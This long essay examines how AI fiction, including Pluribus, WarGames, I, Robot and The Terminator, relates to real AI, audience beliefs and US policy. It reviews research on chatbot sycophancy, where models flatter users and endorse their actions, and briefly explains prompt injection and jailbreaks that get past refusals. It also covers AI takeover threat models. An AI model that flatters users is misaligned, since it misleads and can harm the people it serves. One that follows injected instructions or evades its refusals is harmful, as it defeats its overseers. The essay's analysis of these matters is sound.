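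Gilligan had the premise before language models became prominent, but not all the scripts, so Gizmodo's *‘Pluribus’ May Not Be About AI, But Vince Gilligan Hates It Regardless* goes too far in summarising him as having written the show by then. The writers returned from a strike in October 2023 to finish the last two of the nine episodes, and filming began the following February. The use of AI had been one of the main disputes in the strike. Just after it ended, Gilligan called ChatGPT a "plagiarism machine", as Shacknews' *Breaking Bad creator Vince Gilligan calls AI a 'plagiarism machine'* reports. In Esquire Singapore's *Vince Gilligan Talks About His Four-Season Plan for Pluribus* (2026), he says that ChatGPT appalled him when it came out and that he probably thought there might be "some resonance" with his series.

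Chatbots could have influenced some of the details. In the seventh episode Manousos (Carlos-Manuel Vesga), an immune man who hates the Others, turns down their help, saying that everything they could offer him is stolen. That sounds very like Gilligan's complaint about AI. But the Others have taken over people's bodies and memories, so the remark makes sense within the story without any reference to ChatGPT. In their interviews, neither Gilligan nor Gordon Smith, who wrote the grenade episode, traces a scene to a chatbot.

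Jeff Hiller's performance as Larry, one of the Others, certainly had a source other than AI. He received an Emmy nomination for about seven minutes on screen. According to *Jeff Hiller earns Emmy nod in Apple TV's 'Pluribus'* (Brohi, 2026), he was trying to convey "extreme love" but heard that he had played ChatGPT.

Gilligan and the AI companies most likely arrived at similar behaviour separately. A writer who imagines a world devoted to pleasing one person will naturally give that person companions who praise her, apologise and hardly ever say no. Training chatbots partly on whether users like their answers encourages the same behaviour. Viewers' own interests also influenced how they interpreted the show. Siegler admitted that he was probably projecting, given what he usually writes about, and the TechRadar editor said much the same.

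### What the makers will and won't say

Ridley Scott has spent decades telling people what Deckard is, but Vince Gilligan regrets giving similar explanations on a podcast about *Breaking Bad*. He told Variety, according to Gizmodo, that he now follows advice the director Michael Mann gave him in 2002, to tell a good story and leave the theme to the audience. After winning an Emmy for *Pluribus* in September 2026, he called the series "timely via hindsight" on AI. He said that readings about AI, loneliness and loss "all have validity", and that he would probably get the meaning wrong (TheWrap's *'Pluribus' Creator Vince Gilligan Shares Promising Update on Show's Return*).

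Smith's position is similar. He told The Hollywood Reporter that he wouldn't call anybody's reading incorrect and that some things about AI resonate with how the Others operate. He joked that the series would never "beat those allegations" of being against AI. Looper presents this as an admission that the theory is inaccurate, but the remarks it quotes contain no such admission. Smith objects to any single answer. In Milici's *Pluribus writer says he has no plans to reveal what the sci-fi*, he argues that if he announced that the show was a metaphor for not using your phone, nobody would need to watch it.

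Seehorn was surprised when journalists began asking about AI. She told Deadline that she could see the comparison now but had tried not to think about themes while playing Carol, and that Gilligan doesn't write to a theme (as reported in Esquire Singapore, *Was Pluribus About AI?*, August 2026).

The closing credits include the sentence "This show was made by humans," which, according to Milici, led some viewers to conclude that the story was about dependence on AI. When Variety asked Gilligan about the line, he said that he hates AI and called it "the world's most expensive and energy-intensive plagiarism machine". The line is a claim about how people made the series, and Gilligan's dislike of AI explains why he wanted it there. A series on any subject could carry the same line, so it does not show that this story is about AI.

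Gilligan says he would write a quite different story about AI. He told Variety that if a machine ever became sentient, the companies that owned it would be making money from a slave. He thinks other writers have already told that story too many times.

### The case for the AI reading, and its rivals

The best argument for the AI reading is that the Others resemble chatbots in several ways, including their pooled knowledge, their eagerness to help and their trouble with sarcasm. Viewers in 2025 also had daily experience of software that behaved rather like this, which viewers in 2016 did not. Some philosophers believe that a story means what an informed audience would take it to mean when it appears. If they are right, when Gilligan had the idea matters less than when the show was broadcast.

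Other readings also fit well. Gilligan worried during the pandemic that people would take *Pluribus* for a Covid show, though he had begun working out the plot before Covid. One journalist told Seehorn that the series was a metaphor for depression, in which being told to cheer up is like hearing a foreign language. Seehorn was impressed, as was Vesga, who heard the same theory from someone else, as Phillipson (2025) reports in *Why Vince Gilligan won't shut down your Pluribus theories*. GBH's *In Pluribus, isolation is the price of a frictionless life* (2025) connects the series with loneliness, and an essay in e-flux (2026) attributes its success to the growing number of people who live alone.

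Some viewers see the Others as a kind of intervention for Carol, who drinks heavily and has a breathalyser in her car. In *Pluribus fan theory connects hive mind directly to Carol*, Tilly (2025) quotes Smith as saying that this reading "harmonizes very strongly" with his experience of addicts. In *Pluribus Episode 3 Analysis*, the political scientists Dyson and Dudas discuss the grenade episode as a story about the "Amazonification of everything". Earlier in that episode, Carol finds her supermarket empty, complains, and gets it restocked at once. The grenade delivery would be as familiar to someone who often shops online but has never used a chatbot as it would be to a chatbot user.

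| Reading | What fits | What fits less well |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | Pooled knowledge, constant help, a misread joke | The Others have human bodies and want to absorb Carol |
| The pandemic | A virus, empty streets, weeks of isolation | The Others leave Carol alone because her anger hurts them, not to avoid infection |
| Depression | Carol is miserable among people who want her to be happy | Manousos, who isn't under her influence, also thinks the Others are a threat |
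| Addiction | Carol's drinking, and an offer of peace | Treatment should give her back control of herself, and joining would end it |
| Online shopping | Anything she asks for arrives | Nobody sells anything or makes a profit |

None of these readings accounts for everything, but the AI reading does at least as well as the rest. Gilligan had the idea before both ChatGPT and Covid, so the date doesn't favor either the AI reading or the pandemic reading. The date is good evidence against the TechRadar editor's separate claim that Gilligan is deliberately warning people about AI, and his account of where the premise came from makes that intention unlikely. He did tell TIME, though, that he would be "happy" if the show turned people off AI.

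It is therefore reasonable to watch *Pluribus* as a story about chatbots, but not to insist that they are its hidden subject. Because several readings fit the show well, viewers are also limited in what they can learn from any one of them. If the same grenade delivery can stand for a chatbot or an online shop, it can't by itself show that chatbots are dangerous.

### Sycophancy, and where the parallel fails

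Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The closest match in *Pluribus* comes in the fourth episode, when Carol asks Larry about her novels, which she considers rubbish. He is delighted with them and says they are as good as Shakespeare.

Real AI assistants have behaved similarly. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) tested five of them and found that they commented more favourably on an argument or a poem when users said they liked it than when users said they disliked it. The paper also examined records of people choosing between two answers, and found that they tended to prefer the one that agreed with their views. Developers train models on choices like these, so the training can reward flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users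 too much. The company said it had relied too heavily on users' short-term feedback.

Flattery can also affect how people behave. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In its experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated its answers more highly than those of a less flattering model. Newer models may flatter more or less, but training on users' preferences still creates pressure to flatter.

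Viewers who took the Others for flatterers were therefore noticing a real trait of chatbots. But later in Larry's scene, Carol asks what Helen thought of the novels, and he tells her that Helen didn't particularly like them. A sycophantic chatbot would be more likely to say that Helen had adored them. Carol concludes that the Others can't lie, and when she later asks Zosia whether the Joining can be reversed, Zosia keeps silent instead of denying it. Chatbots do state falsehoods, sometimes to agree with the user and sometimes by mistake. Someone who learned from *Pluribus* to discount a chatbot's praise but believe its factual claims would trust it too much.

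The grenade is a poor example of sycophancy, because the Others are obeying Carol rather than agreeing with her. Companies train their public chatbots to refuse requests for help with weapons, although users sometimes get around the refusals. Siegler sees a parallel in the fourth episode, where Carol secretly injects Zosia with a truth drug to find out how to undo the Joining, but Zosia's heart stops before she can answer. He calls this "prompt injecting" by literal injection. In a real prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in a web page or document so that an AI system reading it will follow them. Carol's trick is closer to a jailbreak, in which users word their own request to get past a model's refusals.

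The Others are also kind to Carol while pursuing an aim that she rejects. After she refuses to let them take her stem cells, they begin extracting them from eggs she froze years earlier. Chatbots can be sycophantic without a plan like this, because training that rewards pleasing answers is enough. The TechRadar editor writes that AI is slowly taking over the planet, as the Others did. Whether AI systems could do that is a serious question, but their cheerfulness isn't evidence for or against it.

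The series also gives no reason to think that chatbots have feelings, and Gilligan told Esquire that current AI has no consciousness. The Others are made of living people with human brains, and if they can't lie, their affection for Carol is presumably real within the story. TechRadar's editor thinks Carol resists them because she knows the connection isn't real. She has a better reason to resist, because they can love her and still intend to end her existence as a separate person.

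The parallel works better for dependence. After two episodes, TechRadar's editor asked how long Carol could hold out before accepting the Others as friends. He had received hundreds of emails from readers who were struggling to cope during a ChatGPT outage. He also recalled users who felt that a friend had changed when GPT-5 turned out to be less warm than the previous model. People who write to a technology site about an outage aren't typical users, but their distress resembles what happens to Carol. The Others leave Albuquerque to get away from her anger, and after more than a month alone she paints a message on the street asking them to come back, even though she knows exactly what they want from her. But Carol has almost nobody else to talk to, whereas most people who miss a chatbot still have friends they can call.

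## What studies of viewers have measured

Most of the people who wrote about chatbots in *Pluribus* were critics and technology journalists. Their readings show what a story can suggest to such professionals, but they are a poor guide to what other viewers think. To learn about ordinary audiences, researchers have to run experiments or surveys.

A film about AI could teach a viewer a supposed fact, such as how a Turing test works, or change her attitude, leaving her more afraid of AI or more hopeful about it. Psychologists call it narrative persuasion when a story changes someone's beliefs or attitudes about the real world. The film might instead only give her an image, so that she thinks of HAL's red light when somebody mentions dangerous computers but gets her opinion of the danger from elsewhere. That isn't narrative persuasion, because her beliefs and attitudes haven't changed.

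### Errors that readers take from stories

Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, ran three experiments on how people combine what they read in stories with their general knowledge. Participants read short stories containing information about the real world, some of it false. After a short delay, they answered general-knowledge questions. Correct information in the stories helped them, and false information led them to give wrong answers.

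If a character in a story mentions that Sydney is the capital of Australia, readers who are later asked to name the capital are more likely to say "Sydney" than readers whose story left the remark out. Researchers can be fairly confident that the story caused the wrong answer because they decide which errors appear. They can't be as confident about causes when they survey film audiences.

In *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013), researchers tested people's knowledge both before and after the stories. Participants repeated errors from the stories on questions they had earlier answered correctly, including those they had answered with the highest confidence. The effect was equally large for facts people had known and facts they hadn't. Marsh, Balota and Roediger found in *Learning facts from fiction* that false information in stories also misled healthy older adults, so the effect isn't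 limited to students.

People also forget where they learned things. In an experiment in *Fact learning*, participants said whether they remembered learning each answer, just knew it, or merely found it familiar. Two days later, they said they just knew many of the answers they had first remembered from the stories. This shift was greater for correct than for false information, so forgetting the source doesn't especially favour errors. But it does make surveys less reliable, because people can't report learning something from a film if they've forgotten that they did. *Memory of fictional information* (2023) argues that confusion about sources can't by itself explain how fiction influences beliefs.

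### Whether warnings help

In *Learning errors from fiction*, Marsh and Fazio (2006) tested whether a warning would make readers trust stories less and so learn fewer errors from them. Students warned that the stories might contain errors relied on them just as much as students who weren't warned. In a second experiment, they warned everyone and gave some people stories that a twelve-year-old could read easily. Simpler prose should leave more attention for spotting errors, but these readers learned as many errors as those with harder stories.

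In a third experiment, readers had to look for errors after every sentence, and they later repeated fewer of them. They still repeated about 5% of the errors they had noticed, according to *Research Bulletin* (Dreyer, 2013), a summary on a blog about the psychology of fiction. Dreyer concludes that people switch off their critical faculties when they read fiction. The low figure suggests that they can use those faculties when made to, but mostly don't otherwise. Pointing out the errors for them isn't a reliable substitute and can backfire, according to *Ironic Effects of Drawing Attention to Story Errors* (Eslick, Fazio and Marsh, 2011).

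Arcos, Hausman and Storm (2023), in *The Potential Benefits of Truth Checking as a Learning Activity*, note that several earlier studies of checking used true statements that participants mostly knew already. People watching a film about AI often lack that kind of knowledge. A reader who stops to think can catch a wrong capital city, but most viewers of *2001* couldn't have caught a mistake about computers however carefully they listened.

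The errors in these experiments are also incidental to the plot, which limits what we can learn from them about robots. Searle's test would count a wrong capital city in a story as a mistake, but not a conscious robot. The experiments therefore apply most directly to the technical asides in films about AI. If Garland had not corrected the account of the Turing test in *Ex Machina*, for example, some viewers might well have learned a wrong definition of it. Experiments about capital cities can't show whether those viewers would also come to think that a machine can feel.

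### Being lost in a story

Absorption in a story, which researchers call transportation and measure with a questionnaire, may be more relevant to attitudes. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) summarises an influential study by Green and Brock (2000), which found that the more immersed people were in a story, the more likely they were to form beliefs that agreed with it and the better they thought of its protagonist. This doesn't prove that immersion changes minds, since people may become immersed more easily in stories they already agree with.

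Immersion might affect facts and attitudes differently. *Learning misinformation from fictional sources* considers two opposing possibilities. A reader immersed in a story may have less access to what she knows, and so miss errors. But she is also busy working out how the characters and events fit together, so she may hardly notice an incidental fact. A viewer gripped by Ava's escape could forget everything Caleb said about the Turing test and still come out with strong feelings about Ava.

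Nader and colleagues also point out that fiction has the most influence when people have few other sources on a subject. Many Americans get much of their second-hand information about disease from television, which is why health campaigners care about the accuracy of medical dramas. Most cinema-goers in 1968 had never used a computer, so they had little to compare *2001* with, whereas a viewer in 2026 can compare a film's robot with the chatbot on her phone.

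### Where people say they learned about AI

*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports a July 2019 survey of 10,005 people in eight countries, conducted for Google with the polling firm Ipsos. Asked where they had learned about AI, 40% mentioned films or television shows, compared with 45% for social media, 42% for television reports and commentaries, and 13% for using AI products. The last figure would presumably be much higher now.

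This shows that fiction is a common source, but it doesn't show what people learned from it. Someone who first heard of thinking machines in *Star Wars* and someone who concluded from *The Terminator* that such machines will revolt could give the same answer.

Kelley and colleagues also asked what feelings the phrase "artificial intelligence" brought to mind. In Australia, Canada, the United States and France, between 30% and 33% of people gave worried answers. In India, only 9% did, and 36% were excited. Hollywood films alone probably don't explain the contrast, because Indians watch them too. But respondents on Indian survey panels are known for giving answers they think will please, which may have exaggerated the difference.

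*Shaping Machines in Our Image* (Negi, Negi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 151 students and scholars at the Central University of Jammu in India. About 48% watched Hollywood science fiction at least three times a year, compared with 25% for Bollywood science fiction. Of all respondents, 67.5% agreed that science fiction films had influenced their views of AI.

The abstract presents this as a finding that films were a "primary influence", but students could agree that films had an influence without ranking them above news, teachers or ChatGPT. Just over half the students also watched science fiction films at most twice a year, so at least 28 of the 151 reported an influence from films they seldom or never watched. A few films may have made a lasting impression on them years earlier. They may also have agreed because it seems reasonable that films influence people.

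Self-reports can also be wrong in the other direction. If people retain an idea from a story but forget where they got it, some of those who denied any influence may have been influenced. The 67.5% could be too high or too low, and the survey can't show which.

Self-selection may also have skewed Negi and colleagues' results. They sent their questionnaire to departments with 634 students, and fewer than a quarter replied. Students who like science fiction were probably more willing to answer questions about it, and films may also affect them most.

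*Scary Robots*, a British survey by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, asked people about the eight hopes and fears that Cave and Dihal had found in stories. It did not ask them to trace their own influences. According to Kelley and colleagues, a strong majority of the eight produced more concern than excitement. The survey is good evidence of how people feel when someone describes a robot uprising to them, for example, but not of where the feeling came from.

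### Realism and belief in an American survey

Nader and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to connect beliefs about AI with films. In spring 2020 they surveyed 1,222 people in the United States, with quotas to match the population in age, education and gender. They tested the prediction that two groups would be more likely to believe that AI can do what it does in films: people who get information about AI from entertainment, and people who think entertainment portrays AI realistically.

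The survey gave little support to the first prediction. People who named entertainment as a source were somewhat more likely than others to think that AI could replace human jobs or carry out surveillance, but so were people who named the news. Getting information from entertainment had no significant relationship with believing that AI could take over the world, which is a very familiar film plot. Most people had several sources, so the survey couldn't isolate those who knew about AI only from films.

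The second prediction fit the results better. Of the 1,222 people, 455 thought entertainment portrays AI realistically, 175 thought it doesn't, and the rest gave neither answer. The percentages below come from Nader and colleagues' published counts. The first and last rows exclude people who were neutral on the row's statement.

| Belief about AI | Think portrayals are realistic | Think they are not | Odds ratio |
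|---|---|---|---|
| I could have an emotional relationship with an AI | 42% | 15% | 4.0 |
| AI can take over the world | 24% | 19% | 1.3 |
| AI can replace human jobs | 54% | 69% | 0.5 |
| AI can run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% | 0.6 |
| I am optimistic about the future of AI | 83% | 64% | 2.8 |

Among people who thought portrayals were realistic, 153 could imagine an emotional relationship with an AI and 208 couldn't. In the other group, 23 could and 126 couldn't. Nader and colleagues describe this as "nearly 4 times more likely", but roughly 4 is the odds ratio. The odds are the number who could divided by the number who couldn't, or about 0.74 in the first group and 0.18 in the second. As a share of each group, 42% of the first and 15% of the second could imagine such a relationship, a difference of less than three times.

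The result for world takeover is weaker than the published p-value of 0.005 suggests. The two groups differ by only five percentage points, and a chi-squared test, a standard check on whether such a gap could be chance, gives a p-value of about 0.19 when applied to them alone. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05. The published value may be lower because that test also included people who gave a neutral answer about realism.

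Even the large difference over relationships doesn't show that films changed anyone's mind, because the belief may have come first. Somebody who already thinks she could love an AI will naturally find *Her*, in which a man falls in love with his operating system, more realistic than somebody who thinks the idea is absurd will. The survey question makes this especially likely, since people can only judge whether a portrayal is realistic by comparing it with what they already think AI is like.

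Some other characteristic might also explain both answers. Respondents who were younger, male, more educated or living in cities were more likely to say they could have an emotional relationship with an AI. If the same people also tend to find films realistic, the two answers would be correlated even if neither caused the other. Nader and colleagues suggest that films in which men fall for female machines, such as *Her* and *Ex Machina*, may have influenced men in particular. But men were also more optimistic about AI in general, and *Ex Machina*, in which the robot leaves her admirer locked in a building, seems an unlikely source of that optimism.

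Comparing people who have seen films about AI with people who haven't wouldn't solve the problem. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2016 survey for CBS News in which only 19% of people had seen none of several AI films, including *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Those people probably differ from others in more than their taste in films. Random assignment, as in the experiment with *The Terminator* proposed earlier, deals with this because chance decides who watches what. Because people quickly forget the source of what they know, the researchers should question participants again some weeks later.

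Nader and colleagues also suggest that their results may reflect people getting better at separating realistic portrayals from unrealistic ones, and learning only from those they find believable. The realism ratings are consistent with this. A majority called *Black Mirror* (57%), *Her* (54%) and *I, Robot* (51%) realistic, but only 35% said so of the *Terminator* films and 29% of *The Matrix*. Viewers this selective could still misjudge what is realistic, since *I, Robot* is about a computer that tries to take over the world for humanity's own good. The experiments on story errors also suggest that people are less careful with fiction than these ratings imply.

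### *I, Robot* from memory

Dorfling (2020), in *Portrayals and Perceptions of Cinematic Artificial Intelligence*, a master's dissertation at the University of South Africa, studied *I, Robot* (2004) and *Chappie* (2015), recruiting people who had seen them from film discussion groups on social media. He received 57 complete responses for *I, Robot*, in which a detective who distrusts robots investigates a death with the help of Sonny, a robot with feelings, while a central computer called VIKI tries to take control of humanity.

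Of the 57 viewers, 86% cared about at least one robot in the film, and those who explained their answers named Sonny. Only three said the film had changed their opinion on whether anyone could create conscious humanoid robots, and 65% said it hadn't. Most of these viewers therefore felt for a robot without revising their view of real ones, which is consistent with Van Leeuwen's distinction between imagining and believing. Some may have kept their opinion because they already thought conscious robots were possible.

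Viewers also disagreed about whether the film showed its robots in a positive light. About 39% thought it did and 33% thought it didn't. Alex Proyas, the director, said he saw the film's message about technology as very optimistic and didn't see the robots only as robots. A film is unlikely to shift its audience's views in one direction if viewers disagree about its message.

Roughly half the respondents disagreed with the statement that they felt *more* positive about future AI after seeing *I, Robot*. Dorfling reports that these respondents felt less positive, but people whose feelings had stayed the same could also have disagreed. Only 9% agreed, so the survey gives little sign that the film made people more hopeful. It also gives no clear evidence that the film made them more fearful.

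He concludes that the two films affected people's attitudes immediately after viewing, but not for long. This is plausible, but his study couldn't establish it because he questioned people only once, up to ten years after they had seen the film, and relied on their memory of how they had felt at the time. Measuring a short-lived effect would require asking the same people before the film, right after it and again later.

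His respondents were also unusual. Of those who answered about *I, Robot*, 88% were men, and by his criteria 75% belonged to groups that tend to be optimistic about technology. People who discuss films online have probably seen many stories about robots, so one more may have affected them less than it would someone who rarely watches science fiction.

Dorfling's other main conclusion, which has better support, is that viewers used the films as visual aids to picture ideas about AI that they had acquired elsewhere. Almost half (49%) had thought of *I, Robot* at least once when they came across something else about AI, though 63% denied that the film had improved their understanding of AI and consciousness.

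### Pictures without beliefs

For films about AI, these surveys clearly support only one of the three effects, borrowing an image. They don't establish whether the films change attitudes. The laboratory experiments make it likely that viewers pick up false facts from technical asides, but those experiments used written stories about general knowledge.

Nader and colleagues provide the best evidence that people can associate AI with fictional images without believing that real AI matches them. When asked which images they associated with AI in entertainment, 43% of participants chose killer robots and 35% chose self-aware robots. Only 19% of the same participants thought that real AI can take over the world, and 7% thought it can feel emotion. Most of the fictional AIs Osawa studied belong to types that are usually conscious, so if audiences simply believed the films they watched, far more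 than 7% would have said that AI can feel emotion.

People also use film images when nobody has asked them about films. Nader and colleagues asked for one word to describe AI, and 37% of people gave a word for a robot or android. Others named HAL 9000 or R2-D2. In Kelley and colleagues' survey, one Australian thought AI might be the start of something amazing or "the beginning of the end (a la Terminator)". An American asked whether nobody else watched films, since in science fiction "It ALWAYS ends badly". The Australian seems to use the film as shorthand for a fear that many people share. The American offers films as evidence. Hermann and the Royal Society worry about that inference, but one remark isn't enough to tell how common it is.

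A film can also prompt viewers to discuss an idea that it doesn't contain. Before their survey, Nader and colleagues held discussion groups with students and staff at the University of Texas and showed them clips from *Terminator 2*. Only one participant thought that an AI apocalypse was realistic, and said it would be nothing like the films. The participant thought it more likely that an AI brilliant in one way and stupid in another would destroy the world by accident while trying to "optimize some product". This is close to the paperclip thought experiment that Garland applied to HAL, but it isn't in *Terminator 2*, where the machines set out to wipe out humanity.

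A fictional image may still matter when people argue about a real machine. After New York's police acquired robot dogs from Boston Dynamics in 2020, many residents thought of "Metalhead", a *Black Mirror* episode in which similar machines hunt people. City councillors mentioned the resemblance when they denounced the robots, and the police ended the contract in April 2021. The episode gave critics a vivid comparison, but someone who had never seen it could have objected just as strongly.

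## WarGames and Mission: Impossible: films that reached presidents

Two American presidents watched films about dangerous computers before signing orders on related subjects, and journalists have often credited the films with helping to prompt them. Ronald Reagan saw *WarGames* in June 1983 and signed NSDD-145, a directive on computer security, in September 1984. Joe Biden saw *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* before signing an executive order on AI in October 2023.

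### What Reagan asked

In *WarGames*, a teenager called David Lightman (Matthew Broderick) has his computer dial phone numbers until another computer answers. He gets into a machine at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, mistakes its war simulation for a game, and nearly starts a nuclear war. The NORAD computer concludes that the only way to win such a war is not to play.

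Lawrence Lasker, one of the writers of *WarGames*, had known the Reagans since childhood. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity*, he says he arranged for them to see the film at Camp David, where they watched it on Saturday 4 June, the day after it opened. The best-known account of what followed, Kaplan's (2016) *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, draws on interviews and on documents from Reagan's presidential library. The following Wednesday, Reagan was discussing arms talks with his advisers and 16 members of Congress when he put down his notes and described the plot in detail. He then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey returned a week later and told him the problem was "much worse than you think".

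Other accounts differ. The Los Angeles Times' *The Reagan Presidency* (1991) puts the meeting on the Monday, with several Democratic congressmen, and doesn't mention a question to Vessey. In this version, Reagan says he doesn't understand computers very well but the young man obviously did, because he "had tied into NORAD!" Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was at the screening, told MEL Magazine that Nancy Reagan asked "Could that really happen?" as soon as the film ended. Both Reagans may have asked this question. In all three accounts, Reagan later brought up the film with congressmen.

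The meaning of "something like this" is less clear. Kaplan thinks Reagan was asking whether somebody could break into the military's most sensitive computers, and Vessey's staff understood the question that way. Weinberg thought Nancy Reagan was asking about a computer malfunction that nearly causes a nuclear disaster. He later wrote in The Washington Times (2018) that Reagan worried about an accidental launch. These are different claims about the real world, because keeping teenagers out of NORAD's computers wouldn't help if the computers themselves gave a false alarm. Nobody in any of the accounts asks whether a military computer could have a mind of its own.

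Reagan's question suggests that he thought a teenager might be able to get into NORAD, as in the film, but was not sure. He would have had no reason to ask if he had already believed it or dismissed it as only a story. Lewis's readers could answer such a question from their own experience, but Reagan had little experience of computers, so he asked someone who could find out.

### Where the answer came from

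Vessey's staff passed the question to Donald Latham, an assistant secretary of defense who had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Latham had much better evidence than the film offered. Kaplan says he answered as he did because he knew that the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications systems, and that those countries could one day do the same to the United States.

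But the film and the Pentagon's answer shared a source. While writing the script, Lasker and his co-writer, Walter Parkes, worried that the military would have closed its computers to public telephone lines. They consulted Willis Ware, a RAND Corporation computer scientist who had helped design the software for NORAD's real computer. In a 1967 paper, Ware had warned that skilled people could break into networked computers and roam around inside them. He told the writers that the NORAD computer was supposed to be closed, but some officers left a way in so they could work from home at weekends.

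Ware had more influence on the story of *WarGames* than Minsky had on that of *2001*, because he confirmed the step on which the plot depends. He was also an old friend of Latham's, and their friendship was one reason Latham knew about the danger so early. Ware had therefore influenced both the film that prompted Reagan's question and the man who answered it. Latham's answer was still a real check on the idea, because he also knew what the NSA was doing and didn't rely only on his friend's opinion.

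David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, told MEL Magazine that many scientists advise film-makers in the hope of frightening the public into supporting a cause. He calls this the "WarGames Effect". WarGames did reach a president, but the name fits Ware's part less well, since the writers approached him and neither account suggests that he was trying to reach one.

### Fifteen months to a directive

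Kaplan writes that Reagan's question set off a series of memos and studies that ended in NSDD-145. But officials were working on the problem before the film opened. According to briefing notes in the CIA's *Agenda Two Hundred and Fifty-ninth Meeting* (1983), the intelligence agencies' central staff was already studying computer security in January of that year, and its director was considering a new interagency body to make recommendations. A memo in the same file says the agencies had now "discovered" the subject. The government also had a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications, PD/NSC-24, which NSDD-145 eventually replaced.

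Work on replacing the 1977 directive began less than three months after Reagan saw the film. A member of the National Security Council's staff formed a small group to rewrite it, and the group first met on 29 August 1983. An early draft, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), survives with a cover note of 7 September addressed to the CIA's deputy director. The NSA's draft extended the telecommunications policy to computers, which the note describes as a significant change of scope.

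The timing and the new subject fit Kaplan's account. The cover note doesn't mention *WarGames*, but its author was alerting a superior to a dispute between agencies and had little reason to discuss where the idea came from.

That dispute makes it harder to trace the directive directly to the film. Internal CIA papers from February 1984 record that the deputy director had managed to get computer security removed from the draft. The NSA then wrote another draft, which reportedly contained "all the things we were against in the earlier version". So even if Reagan's question first brought computers into the revision, the NSA had to put them back.

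A House subcommittee had also published a report on computer security in April 1984, five months before Reagan signed NSDD-145. GAO, the congressional watchdog, testified in *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) that the directive was in line with the main thrust of the subcommittee's recommendations.

The directive's wording doesn't show the film's influence either. In a late draft, the White House wrote that advances in microelectronics were erasing the distinction between telecommunications and computing, and gave priority to computers connected to telecommunications. In the film, Lightman dials into such a computer, but Ware had identified the same weakness 16 years earlier.

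The evidence supports a more modest claim about *WarGames* than the one in New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*, which calls the film one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy. The film led President Reagan to ask a question that a few officials could already answer, and his interest probably helped them get a hearing. But Congress overrode their policy, NSDD-145, which had put the NSA in charge of securing computers far outside the military. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat who didn't want a spy agency involved in Americans' daily lives, sponsored the law that overrode it.

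Some members of Congress seem to have treated the film more like evidence than Reagan did. Kevin Bankston, a technology and privacy lawyer, told MEL Magazine that committees considering the first federal laws against hacking watched clips from it, and that it was "even described as a realistic depiction" of the threat. Thanks to Ware, that was a fair description of the break-in, but the committees couldn't learn from clips how often such break-ins happened or which computers were most at risk.

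### Biden and the Entity

The villain of *Dead Reckoning* is the Entity, a sentient AI that sinks a submarine in the opening minutes and kills its crew. It later tries to take over world politics by manipulating digital information. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, watched the film with him at Camp David. Reed told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

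Reed took for granted that Biden was already concerned before he saw the film. His remark is also an aide's impression. There is no record of anything Biden said or asked about the film, whereas Reagan's question can be compared with the answer he received.

In *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*, Drezner, a political scientist who writes about popular culture, quotes the Associated Press report at length on what else Biden had seen. Over several months, Biden's science advisers discussed AI at two meetings and his cabinet at two more, and he questioned technology executives and civil society groups. He saw fake images of himself and his dog, and heard software that can imitate a voice from a three-second recording. Drezner suspects that these fakes affected Biden more than the *Mission: Impossible* film did, and that the film had more effect on Reed.

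The fakes were certainly better evidence than the film, because anyone who hears a machine imitate a voice knows that it is possible. They may also have made the Entity's deceptions more believable, since the two are similar. But they gave Biden no reason to expect a sentient machine that sinks submarines. Most of the order didn't depend on such a machine, since it covered privacy, discrimination, consumers and workers as well as safety and security.

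Other outlets soon made stronger claims than Reed had. Fortune (2023) reported that the Entity "helped inspire" the order. The A.V. Club's headline, *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission*, contradicts Reed, who said that Biden was already concerned. Drezner looked through several of these stories and found nothing about the order beyond the original report. Popverse more carefully noted that the order had been months in the making and that Reed's interview doesn't make clear when Biden saw the film. If he saw it in October, his staff had probably done most of the work on the order by then.

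The order lasted less than 15 months. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

### *The Terminator* as a warning

*The Terminator* (1984) did not lead to a presidential order, but people often invoke it when they argue about AI. In the film, an AI called Skynet starts a nuclear war and then sends a robot assassin back in time to kill the mother of its human opponents' leader. In 2023 an interviewer from CTV News asked the director, James Cameron, whether he shared the fears of AI pioneers who were warning about the technology. He said he absolutely did, and added, "I warned you guys in 1984, and you didn't listen."

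A warning is an assertion, so by Searle's standard Cameron needed grounds for his. It is unclear what he was asserting. In Geek Culture's *Terminator’s James Cameron Weighs In On AI Threat*, he says that the biggest danger is the use of AI in weapons and predicts the equivalent of a nuclear arms race. But the film is mostly about a killer robot in human form hunting a waitress, and Cameron says the idea came from a dream, an account that gives BFI's *The Terminator came to me in a dream* its title. He may still have meant the film as a warning, but his saying so 39 years later is weak evidence that he did, and a dream is no evidence that machines will turn on people. The pioneers' reasons have to be judged on their own merits.

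Some people who take the danger seriously wish that discussions of it would leave out *The Terminator*. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a London think tank's report for policymakers, Eden (2016) complains that articles illustrated with Schwarzenegger's cyborg face give readers a dumbed-down idea of the risk. Eden says that nearly all careful writers on superintelligence reject the idea that machines will spontaneously become hostile, because it projects human traits onto them. These writers instead fear that machines will be indifferent to people, as in the paperclip thought experiment, and an indifferent machine would not need a humanoid body to do harm.

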